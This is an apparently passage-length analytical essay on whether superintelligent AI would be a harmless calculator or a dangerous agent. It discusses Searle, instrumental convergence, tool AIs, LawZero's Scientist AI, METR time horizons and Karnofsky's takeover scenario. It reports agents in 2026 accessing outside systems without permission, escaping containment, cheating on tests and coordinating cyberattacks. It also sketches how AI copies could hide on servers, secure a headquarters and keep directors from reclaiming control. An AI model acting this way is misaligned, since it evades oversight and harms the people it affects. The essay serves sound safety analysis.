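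A reader commented that companies and armies with humans in charge would lose to those without, and that people would eventually have to follow the machine's advice whether they understood it or not. Lee's example doesn't fully answer this. Turing's superiors could judge the bombe by whether it helped produce readable German messages. An owner who asks an AI where to build her next five factories may not know for ten years whether the advice was good. If the AI has been right about smaller matters, she will probably do what it recommends, and her control over the decision will be mainly legal.

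Patel doesn't conclude that AI will be powerless. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, without any single AI outthinking the rest of the world. A firm already has a bank account and the right to sign contracts, and its suppliers trust it because it has paid them before. AI systems that did most of a firm's work could use all of this without having to earn trust from scratch.

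### From capability to power

The distinction between capability and power is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the worry about superintelligence into two causal steps:

1. Greater capability leads to AI systems with more and more power.
2. Greater power leads to a loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, so anyone who wants to keep control has to stop capability from leading to power or stop power from leading to harm. They say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about the first and concentrate on the second, trying to make sure that even a very powerful AI would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the first approach, which limits how much power a capable system gets.

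Narayanan and Kapoor suggest controlling AI with methods from other kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, a program gets only the access its task requires. Monitoring alerts people when a system behaves unexpectedly, and an automatic circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a preset limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls mainly out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using, and they think regulation should help.

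This position is very different from the claim that a calculating machine is powerless, because if outputs couldn't secure power, nobody would need to restrict what an AI can reach. Lee's view is closer to this position than to that claim. In a reply on Understanding AI, he agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he would keep it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. He admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do that. Another reader objects that the proposal would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could produce, and compares it to telling someone who worries about road accidents to avoid cars altogether.

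Controls can also fail. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during tests, AI agents had acted on outside organisations' computer systems without permission. A list of what an AI is authorised to do may therefore understate what it can do.

Even when controls work, least privilege still allows an AI as much power as its task requires. An AI that checks the load on the factory's roof needs only the drawings. An AI whose task is to get the factory built needs a telephone, a budget and the authority to instruct the contractors, and a company that gave it all three would be following the principle correctly. Companies also have reasons to set larger tasks, since an agent that can pay a supplier saves more time than one that has to ask a manager to do it.

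The effect of an output depends on what it is connected to and who acts on it. Suppose an AI writes, "Pour the concrete on Thursday." If the sentence stays in a file that nobody opens, nothing happens. If it goes to a site manager, she may check the weather and choose Friday. If it goes to contractors whose employer has told them to follow the AI's schedule, they will pour the concrete on Thursday.

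## Whether a calculating system has aims

So far, "only calculating" has meant having no effect on the world, but it can also mean wanting nothing. If contractors pour concrete on Thursday because of an AI's schedule, the AI has affected the world, but it may not have wanted them to pour it. This second meaning leads to a different argument that a superintelligence would be harmless, which is that a machine with no desires of its own would have no reason to hurt anyone, however capable or well connected it was.

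### Searle's argument

The philosopher John Searle made this argument in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It builds on his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes of the characters and copies out the reply the book gives. His answers are so good that people outside think he is fluent, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position, because it also handles symbols by rule without knowing what they mean.

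MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the review at length. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer only manipulates symbols according to rules.
2. Manipulating symbols is not enough for consciousness.
3. Without consciousness, a machine has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
4. A machine could set out by itself to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
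5. So no computer will set out by itself to destroy us.

Searle accepts that a person could program robots to kill everyone they see. But he thinks a computer could not decide on its own to kill people, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations".

In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Searle added that even the information in a computer depends on conscious minds, just as the information in a book or a temperature gauge does. On this view, the word "Thursday" in the factory's schedule is only a pattern of electrical charges until someone reads it.

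None of this implies that computers will be bad at anything. Searle says that the right behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. A machine could therefore surpass people at bargaining and management without wanting anything, in his sense of the word.

### Winning without wanting to win

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to Searle, Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because a player has to be conscious of playing. MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. They would care about which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not about whether it counts as a chess player.

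In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts Searle's thought experiment for the sake of argument. He grants that a chess program has no desires, and says it has "z-desires" instead, where the z stands for zombie. A program adjusts how much weight it gives to different features of a position by playing many fast games against itself. If it comes to give a high weight to having both rooks on the same file, it will tend to move them there, though no programmer told it to. The effect on its opponent is the same whether the program has a desire or a z-desire to put them there.

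Hibbard (2014) similarly replies in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Bostrom had already written in his book that his definition of superintelligence is neutral on consciousness, and he had called "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns in a footnote.

These replies refute the fourth step of Searle's argument. A machine without a motive can still be dangerous if its behaviour reliably steers towards a harmful outcome. A system steers if it looks for another way to reach an outcome when one way is blocked, as Deep Blue did when Kasparov blocked a line of attack. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, but there is no sign that the software would have worked around an engineer who tried to stop it.

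The replies don't show that Searle is wrong about consciousness, and whether machines are conscious could matter a great deal for how people should treat them. They also don't show how far a machine's steering would extend. Unplugging Deep Blue would have stopped it from winning, but Deep Blue did nothing to prevent this because it could choose only among chess moves and its calculations covered only the board. Häggström goes straight from the rooks to Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that wipes out humanity to make more paperclips. He is right that a lack of real desires would not stop such a machine. But his chess program acquired a new aim within its game, which is much less than acquiring one outside it.

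### Steering beyond the task

Language models are less confined than Deep Blue, because they learn from text about the whole world and developers often give them tools. Researchers have begun to test whether these models steer towards goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way around a grid. Its performance depended on how hard the grid was, but hardly at all on changes irrelevant to the goal, which is some evidence that it was steering. The researchers also found that the model internally represented roughly where it and its goal were. However, features that only looked like goals biased its behaviour.

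*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked inside models writing computer programs, a task with several steps. It found signals that represented the next step before the model wrote it. The same signals could make a model carry out that step in a different programming language, so they represented the step itself and not just the next few words. Searle could still deny that these signals are real intentions, but like intentions, they represent an action in advance and can bring it about.

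In both studies, the goals came from the task. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how OpenAI's o1 model went outside its test environment to fix a broken test. The 2026 intrusions into outside organisations' computer systems were more serious. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

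An agent that cheats may still be pursuing its assigned goal by means that nobody intended. A cyberattack could be a goal in itself or a step towards a better score, and it harms the victim either way. The incidents show that a system can steer well beyond what its developers intended. They are weaker evidence that any system has an aim of its own that it carries from one task to the next.

### Why many aims make resources useful

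Many different aims would give a machine a reason to acquire resources and keep running. A machine can't make coffee, cure a disease or prove a theorem if someone has switched it off, and money and computing power would help with all three. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means. Bostrom applies it even to a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, so in many situations the machine would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself.

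Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea more precise by asking what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals. In a simple case, there are three possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. One choice leads to the first outcome, and another lets the agent decide later between the second and third. The chance that its favourite is among the outcomes it can still reach is:

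first choice: 1/3

second choice: 2/3

An agent with unknown goals is therefore more likely to prefer the choice that keeps more options open. If there were 100 outcomes and one choice kept 99 of them open, the chance that the agent would prefer that choice would be 99 per cent. But Tarsney also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. A large budget and a mining licence, for example, may each allow things that the other doesn't. He concludes that instrumental convergence is partly true but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

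Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that advocates of instrumental convergence fail to distinguish three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and, most strongly, that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might have other goals that kept it from taking too much power, even if power was useful to it.

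This is a good objection to treating instrumental convergence as a proof of catastrophe. The calculation above doesn't answer it, because it treats all goals as equally likely, while developers try to give their systems goals that include some concern for people. Thorstad's evidence that they succeed is less convincing. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can give the right answer in conversation and still behave differently as an agent. The agents in the incidents of 2026 broke into other people's computers, though they could probably have explained why that was wrong.

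### Oracles and tools

One way to avoid these problems might be to build a system that only answers questions, which Bostrom calls an oracle. An oracle has no robots or bank account, but it could still have aims. If its aim were to give correct answers, more computing power would help it, much as it would help the machine that calculates pi.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the organisation, now called MIRI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but doesn't try to maximise anything. If a driver ignores its advice, it just works out another route.

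Karnofsky's tool would consider the possible actions, predict the result of each, score the results by what the user asked for, and report the best action. An agent could make the same calculation and then carry out the action. The difference matters because a person can read the report and decide not to follow it. But a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by connecting its reports to something that acts on them.

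Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks people will do this. His economic argument, which Lee was answering, is that agents will outcompete systems that only give advice. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can choose what to look at, which experiment to try and how long to think about a problem, and it can learn from the results. A tool depends on people to make many of these choices.

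The economic argument has held up well. AI companies are building agents because their customers want them, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. The claim about intelligence is less certain, since language models get much of their ability from predicting text that people have already written, which doesn't require acting in the world. Developers now add a good deal of training in which models try things and are rewarded for success, but it is unclear whether a model trained only to predict text could do as well.

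### A plan for other people to carry out

Even if a tool isn't connected to anything, its plans can have much the same effect as an agent's actions. *Tools want to become agents* observes that when people ask a tool for the best way to use their resources, one of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may give the AI a larger role.

Say the company asks an AI for the plan most likely to get the factory open by October. If the company's own staff run the project, the chance is 60 per cent. If the AI runs it from start to finish, the chance is 80 per cent. But there is a one in four chance that the directors will lose confidence in the AI and take over halfway through, which would bring the chance back down to 60 per cent. The AI compares three plans:

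| Plan | Calculation | Chance of opening by October |
|---|---|---|
| Staff run the project | 0.6 | 60% |
| AI runs it, and the directors can take over | (0.75 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.6) | 75% |
| AI runs it, and a contract stops the directors from taking over | 0.8 | 80% |

The AI recommends the third plan because that plan scored highest. It has no wish to stay in charge and may not know that the plan is about itself. But if the directors sign the contract, the result is the same as if the AI had wanted to keep control and had talked them into it.

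The score also counts only the date. In his reply to critics, which MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that a system that maximises a few variables will often push the others to extremes, including ones that people care about. The fastest plan for the factory might involve pile-driving all night beside a hospital, because the score doesn't count noise.

In this case, the directors can protect themselves by reading the plan. They would notice a contract that took away their authority, and could choose the second plan instead, giving up five percentage points. A tool like the one Karnofsky describes would help by listing the alternatives and their likely consequences. But this protection gets weaker as plans get longer. If the plan had 40,000 steps, the directors would probably check only the first few pages and the total cost.

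It would be safer to have people write the plans and ask the AI only to predict what each would lead to, because the AI would not be searching for clever ways to raise the score. But the company would lose any good ideas its staff had not thought of, and getting such ideas is one of the main reasons to consult a superintelligence.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is trying to build a system that only predicts. He and his colleagues proposed the system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would form theories to explain observed data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

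LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two features of Scientist AI's design. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". If a landowner writes a letter saying that her site never floods, an ordinary language model learns to write similar letters. Scientist AI would treat the letter as evidence that she made the claim, and would separately estimate how likely the site is to flood, given that sellers often say such things.

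The second feature is called consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for what its answers cause. Rewarding a forecaster for being right might seem harmless, but it can create an incentive to influence events. Imagine that an AI predicts whether the landowner will sell. If the company keeps negotiating, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will, but if the AI says there is no chance, the company will give up. A common way to score forecasts is to take the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means a sale and 0 means no sale. Lower scores are better:

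average score for a forecast of 60 per cent: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

score for a forecast of 0 per cent: (0 − 0)² = 0

A system that learned from such scores would learn to say that the landowner won't sell, because saying so makes it true. It would steer the company away from the purchase without wanting anything. Scientist AI would instead get rewards for how well its theories explain the data, so it would gain nothing by ending the negotiations. A difficulty remains, because either forecast would prove accurate if the company believed it. The company could avoid this by asking how likely a sale would be if it kept negotiating regardless of the forecast.

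LawZero's paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), gives a mathematical argument that this kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system if certain conditions hold. According to LawZero, a system could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training would push it to do that. Experiments with large models are needed to find out how closely real training can meet the conditions.

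In late 2026 the project was still mostly theoretical. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail, which estimates the chance that another AI's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero aimed to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models.

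### From predictor to agent

Calculating systems without aims already exist. A weather model doesn't aim for rain or sunshine, and making it ten times as accurate wouldn't change that. The arguments for instrumental convergence apply only to systems that already have goals, so they don't rule out a much more general predictor of the same kind. No one yet knows whether such a predictor could be made as capable as the best agents.

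Training could give such a system aims by accident. LawZero warns of "implicit agency", unintended goal-seeking that may not be visible in a system's answers. Current models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then receive rewards for answers that users approve of. As a result, a model might learn to flatter its users or, in more serious cases, to deceive them or resist being shut down. A developer could introduce the same problem by training a pure predictor to please customers.

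People could also build an agent around a predictor without changing the predictor. LawZero's design allows for actions such as searching or using tools, but leaves them to separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail that withholds answers it rates as too risky. A company in a hurry might leave out the guardrail. Its program could use the predictor to find which of a thousand possible actions would be most likely to get a factory open by October, carry out that action, and repeat the process an hour later. The predictor could answer honestly every time and still have no aims. But the program as a whole would steer towards opening the factory, and if a councillor objected to the permit, it would look for the action most likely to get the factory open anyway.

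## What each picture implies for catastrophic risk

In this debate, a catastrophe usually means the death of much of humanity or a permanent loss of people's control over their own future. How AI might cause one depends on whether a system's skill is broad or narrow, and on whether it pursues goals or only answers questions.

| | Acts on aims | Only answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad skill** | Takeover by capable agents | People gain dominance through its advice |
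| **Narrow skill** | Harm in a field where digital action is enough | Misuse or error |

When people talk about an AI takeover, they usually have in mind a broad system that pursues aims. It could do research, make money, break into computers and recruit helpers, and if its aims conflicted with ours, it could use all these skills against us.

A narrow agent might be good only at breaking into computers. It would be most dangerous where it could test its ideas in seconds and its commands took effect without anyone's approval. Luuk's examples are financial transfers at machine speed and stolen credentials that let an intruder reconfigure a company's cloud computers. To cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to reach something many lives depend on, such as the controls of a power grid.

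A broad adviser with no aims could still make its owners too powerful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first country or company with a superintelligence to keep it under control and use it for military research. The results might include drone swarms, cyberweapons that stop an enemy from retaliating, and missile defences good enough to make nuclear deterrence useless. The owner could then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

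The doctrine also holds that even a small lead would grow. If two countries' AI systems both improve tenfold a year, the systems of a country that is six months ahead will always be about three times as capable as its rival's. The ratio will increase only if better AI also speeds up further improvement, as supporters of the doctrine expect. Even then, the leading country would have to build the missile defences, which takes time and is hard to hide.

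A narrow calculator is dangerous mainly because of what people do with it. A program that predicts how poisonous a molecule is can help chemists avoid poisons or find them. Its errors can do as much harm as misuse if the program is connected to something powerful enough. Luuk points out that rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they inherited control of an autocratic state. In the same way, a crude program that mistook a flock of birds for missiles could start a war if officers acted on its warning.

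### Enough skill for one route

A burglar doesn't have to be better than the householder at cooking, French or bringing up children. He only has to get in, find the jewellery and leave before anyone wakes up. The same reasoning applies to AI:

1. There are several routes to a catastrophe, and each requires some skills but not others.
2. A system can complete a route if it is good enough at every skill the route requires, or can get someone else to supply the skills it lacks.
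3. So a system could cause a catastrophe even if people were better than it at many other things.

A weakness therefore matters less when a machine can work around it. The machine that scored 0.9 for design, 0.9 for finance and 0.1 for buying land had an 8 per cent chance of getting the factory, because it had to bargain with one landowner. If it could instead buy a site in an online auction that it was certain to win, its chance would rise to 81 per cent, though it would be no better at bargaining.

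How capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe depends on how well its targets are defended. A system that can break into any office network may still fail against a bank whose own AI has already found and repaired the flaws. If the defenders are careless, the system may not need to be superhuman.

Lee pointed out that an AI would need people to keep its computers running, so killing them would soon stop the AI too. That dependence makes one kind of catastrophe less likely for now, but it does not protect against people who use AI to dominate others, or against a system that does not need to survive the harm it causes.

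### Numbers instead of genius

Arguments about AI takeover often assume a system with the superpowers that Bostrom describes. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems no better than skilled people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By defeat he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He deliberately leaves aside why they would try, and asks only whether they would succeed.

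He estimates their number from two figures, which he adapts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. One is the computing needed to train the system, and the other is the computing needed to run it:

10³⁰ operations to train ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second to run = 10¹⁶ seconds

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year ≈ 317 million years

Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. It is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

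- The system arrives around 2036 and can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer could do.
- Training costs much more than running, as it does for software such as Windows.
- Running one copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate. With that central estimate, and the same training cost, there would be only 32 million copies.
- The owner can use as much computing for running copies as it used for training.

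Copies also don't need to sleep. If each one works at human speed around the clock, 317 million of them do as many hours of work as 1.4 billion people with full-time jobs of 2,000 hours a year. They might work faster too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the software tasks they complete. (METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.)

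Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and use it to buy computers that run more copies. People could still switch off the computers, so the AI systems would need a safe place to run, which he calls a headquarters. They might pay human allies to rent one, or disguise their activity on a company's servers as the company's own work. From there they could acquire weapons, until attacking them became as unattractive as attacking a small, well-armed country.

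The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that each copy can do whatever a remote worker can. Having many copies can make up for a lack of genius, but not for a lack of breadth. A company with 317 million copies of a program that can only calculate roof loads can't use them for any other work. Copies also share weaknesses. If one falls for a trick, the others probably will too, whereas a human workforce of that size would include some people who saw through it.

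Karnofsky also assumes that the AI systems would act together. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each will keep the others in check. He replies that this won't help if the systems side with each other against people, because the outcome then depends on how many AIs there are and what resources they have. He is right, but his argument then depends mainly on whether the systems coordinate. If half of them remained loyal to their owners, people would have 150 million fast workers on their side.

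### The engineer and the chief executive

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, is the best-known argument that people with AI tools could compete with AI. They accept that AI will surpass people in fields such as software, hacking and parts of science. But they distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as running a country. People can judge a bridge design as soon as it is finished, but they can't judge a national strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

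The distinction between short-term and long-term goals differs from the one between tools and agents. A self-driving car is an agent because it acts in the world, but its goals are short-term. Taking over the world is a long-term goal, since it might require setting up companies, winning elections in several countries and building secret laboratories.

Barak and Edelman argue that humans would lose control only if someone built a powerful AI with long-term goals and such AIs were much more useful in several key fields than AIs with only short-term goals. Without that advantage, people could use short-term AIs to defend themselves. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over the human one.

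Their main reason is that chaos makes the distant future unpredictable, so extra intelligence is wasted on long-term plans. They also cite Swedish test scores, on which doctors averaged 7.4 out of 9 and the chief executives of large companies 6.7, though the chief executives earned three times as much. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

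The Swedish scores are weak evidence, because geniuses are so rare that few leaders would be geniuses even if intelligence helped a lot. The argument about prediction is stronger, but an AI with a ten-year aim could make a plan for this month, see what happened and then make another. If it were better than its rivals at each month's work, it might do well over ten years without a brilliant ten-year plan.

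Barak and Edelman's argument about training is harder to dismiss. Developers can teach a system by rewarding it for success, but long tasks offer few successes to learn from. If every step has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the task, a system will complete about 37 per cent of tasks with 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 with 1,000 steps. Unlike a chess program, which can replay a position, a company also can't rerun a decade to see whether a different strategy would have worked.

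They add that short-term training tends to produce short-term goals. A language model that started writing "blah" over and over would soon predict its own next word almost perfectly. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately and never the total. Developers have since given models much more training on whole tasks, so this argument is less reassuring than it was in 2022.

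One reader commented that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that people couldn't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. Another objected that scientists also make long-term plans, while many politicians don't plan beyond the next election. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that the humans now seem superfluous. They would reply that business is less predictable than chess. That is true, but nobody knows how much protection it gives.

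### Task lengths in 2026

METR's measurements are a partial check. Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, have an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and estimate how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its estimated chance of success is 50 per cent.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives horizons of about four minutes for the leading models of early 2024, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its original task set had too few tasks that long.

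So "short-term" now covers much more than it did when Barak and Edelman wrote. Their view of where AI would be strongest has held up better. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

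There are several reasons not to trust an extension of the trend to a takeover. The calculation treats a takeover as a ten-year project, which would take one person about 20,000 working hours. That is 1,250 times as long as 16 hours, or just over ten doublings, which would take less than four years at the recent rate.

The estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

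Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In January, one of the measure's creators wrote in a note for METR (2026) that a single assumption about how the difficulty of doublings changes can move one forecast of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

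The horizon also covers only some kinds of work. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can mark them. The same note reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at and using a screen, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. None of the tasks involved working with a person over several exchanges, so according to the note, there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean.

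A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a secret plot. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that failed at a third of the steps in a takeover would probably attract attention.

AI does much worse on the companies' own work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to estimate that their AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at the same success rate. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, while a company's researchers know their own projects and work faster. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Still,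 the gap is large, and he finds that the length of real tasks AI can complete is growing much more slowly than the benchmark suggests.

All this gives Barak and Edelman some support, but it doesn't test their central claim, which is about how AI compares with people. METR times its tasks using only the people who finished them, so the horizon doesn't show how often people fail, and most people who try to build a large company or take over a country also fail.

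### Firms without people

Patel predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else. This requires no plot, so it avoids many of the obstacles to a takeover. A firm doesn't have to hide from the authorities or persuade anyone to betray their country, and if its AI manager makes a bad decision, a rival with a better manager takes its customers.

It also shows why a small advantage could be enough. Suppose the two firms in Barak and Edelman's comparison start at the same size, and the one run entirely by AI grows 10 per cent more each year. After 20 years it would be 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times as large as the other and have 87 per cent of their combined business. The human chief executive's shareholders would probably have questioned keeping her long before then.

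Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on how much control people kept. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much of people's work while people remain in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. Shareholders could still tell an automated firm to stop polluting a river, and a government could still tax it. But they also describe a path to permanent disempowerment, in which people hand over economic, political and social roles to AI one at a time. The two outcomes could look alike for years, until people tried to change something and found that firms no longer obeyed their owners or governments.

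This would be much slower than a takeover, so people would have time to respond. But each firm would have a reason to keep automating even if its owners disliked where the economy was heading, because a firm that stopped alone would lose business to competitors.

### Luuk's six conditions

Other writers fear a catastrophe that happens too fast for anyone to respond. Luuk sets out six conditions that would together be enough for one, where "fast" means that a step takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks:

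1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe, or it still lacks some.
3. If it lacks some, it gets it fast.
4. It turns this knowledge into control of something that can cause a catastrophe, also fast.
5. The knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It uses this ability to do harm, and does so fast.

Luuk uses the conditions to compare three routes to catastrophe. In the first, something dangerous already exists and is poorly protected, such as a weapon that a single password can launch. In the second, every step is digital, so the system can learn and act quickly. In the third, the system has to invent something physical, such as a new weapon, and the third condition usually fails because physical experiments are slow. Luuk therefore worries more about the first two routes.

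It is tempting to give each condition a probability and multiply them. Luuk doesn't do this, and there are good reasons not to. The second and third conditions belong together, since what matters is whether the system has the knowledge in time, and the fifth follows almost automatically from the others. That leaves four uncertain conditions. If each has an even chance, multiplying gives:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent

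This is correct only if the conditions are independent. But they could easily have a common cause, such as a race between developers. In a race, developers might build a superintelligence sooner, give it access to more systems, and spend less time checking its aims. Imagine that there is an even chance of a race, and that each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding if there is one and a 10 per cent chance if there isn't. Each condition still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is now:

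(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.33, or 33 per cent

That is about five times the first answer. One condition could also make another less likely. If the first signs of superintelligence frightened governments into cutting AI off from important systems, for example, multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities would exaggerate the danger. The correct method is to estimate how likely each condition is given that the earlier ones have come true.

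The result would also cover only fast catastrophes. Luuk says the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a catastrophe could happen slowly or by accident. Karnofsky's growing population of copies, a country that uses AI to dominate others and an economy of automated firms could all take years. If the fast route has a 6 per cent chance and the slower ones together have an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is about 15 per cent. Showing that one of Luuk's conditions is very unlikely is therefore a good reason to worry less about a sudden catastrophe, but not about a slow or accidental one.

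### Aligning aims or limiting access

Barak and Edelman compare AI safety with the ways people deal with crime. Locks prevent it, punishment deters it, and a good upbringing makes people less likely to want to commit it. In AI, the equivalent of a good upbringing is alignment, which means giving a system aims that fit human interests. They think researchers assume a superintelligence could get past any lock, and have therefore concentrated on alignment.

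On the all-round picture, that assumption is reasonable. A system that is better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning would be good at getting round restrictions, so its makers would want to be sure of its aims before giving it any access. On the calculator picture, access matters most, because what a system with no aims of its own can do depends on what people connect it to and how they choose to use it.

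Luuk prefers to limit a system's access and knowledge, however intelligent it is. Developers would have models give advice by default and ask for approval before acting. The most dangerous actions would need a physical key or the consent of several people, and critical information would be split up so that no single system could read all of it. Luuk concedes that an agent could get round these barriers and act before anyone notices, most likely where everything is digital. Luuk also accepts that alignment would be the only defence left if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence could quickly find and exploit. But engineers can investigate whether a particular bank or power station has such a flaw. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help engineers write software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would also protect against human criminals.

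Another option is to limit how intelligent AI becomes. Luuk argues that this would fail if progress were fast, because nobody could make a running system less intelligent in time, and would be unnecessary if progress were slow, because the other limits would work. This argument overlooks the simplest version, in which developers agree not to train the system. Luuk's stronger objection is that if one developer holds back, another may not.

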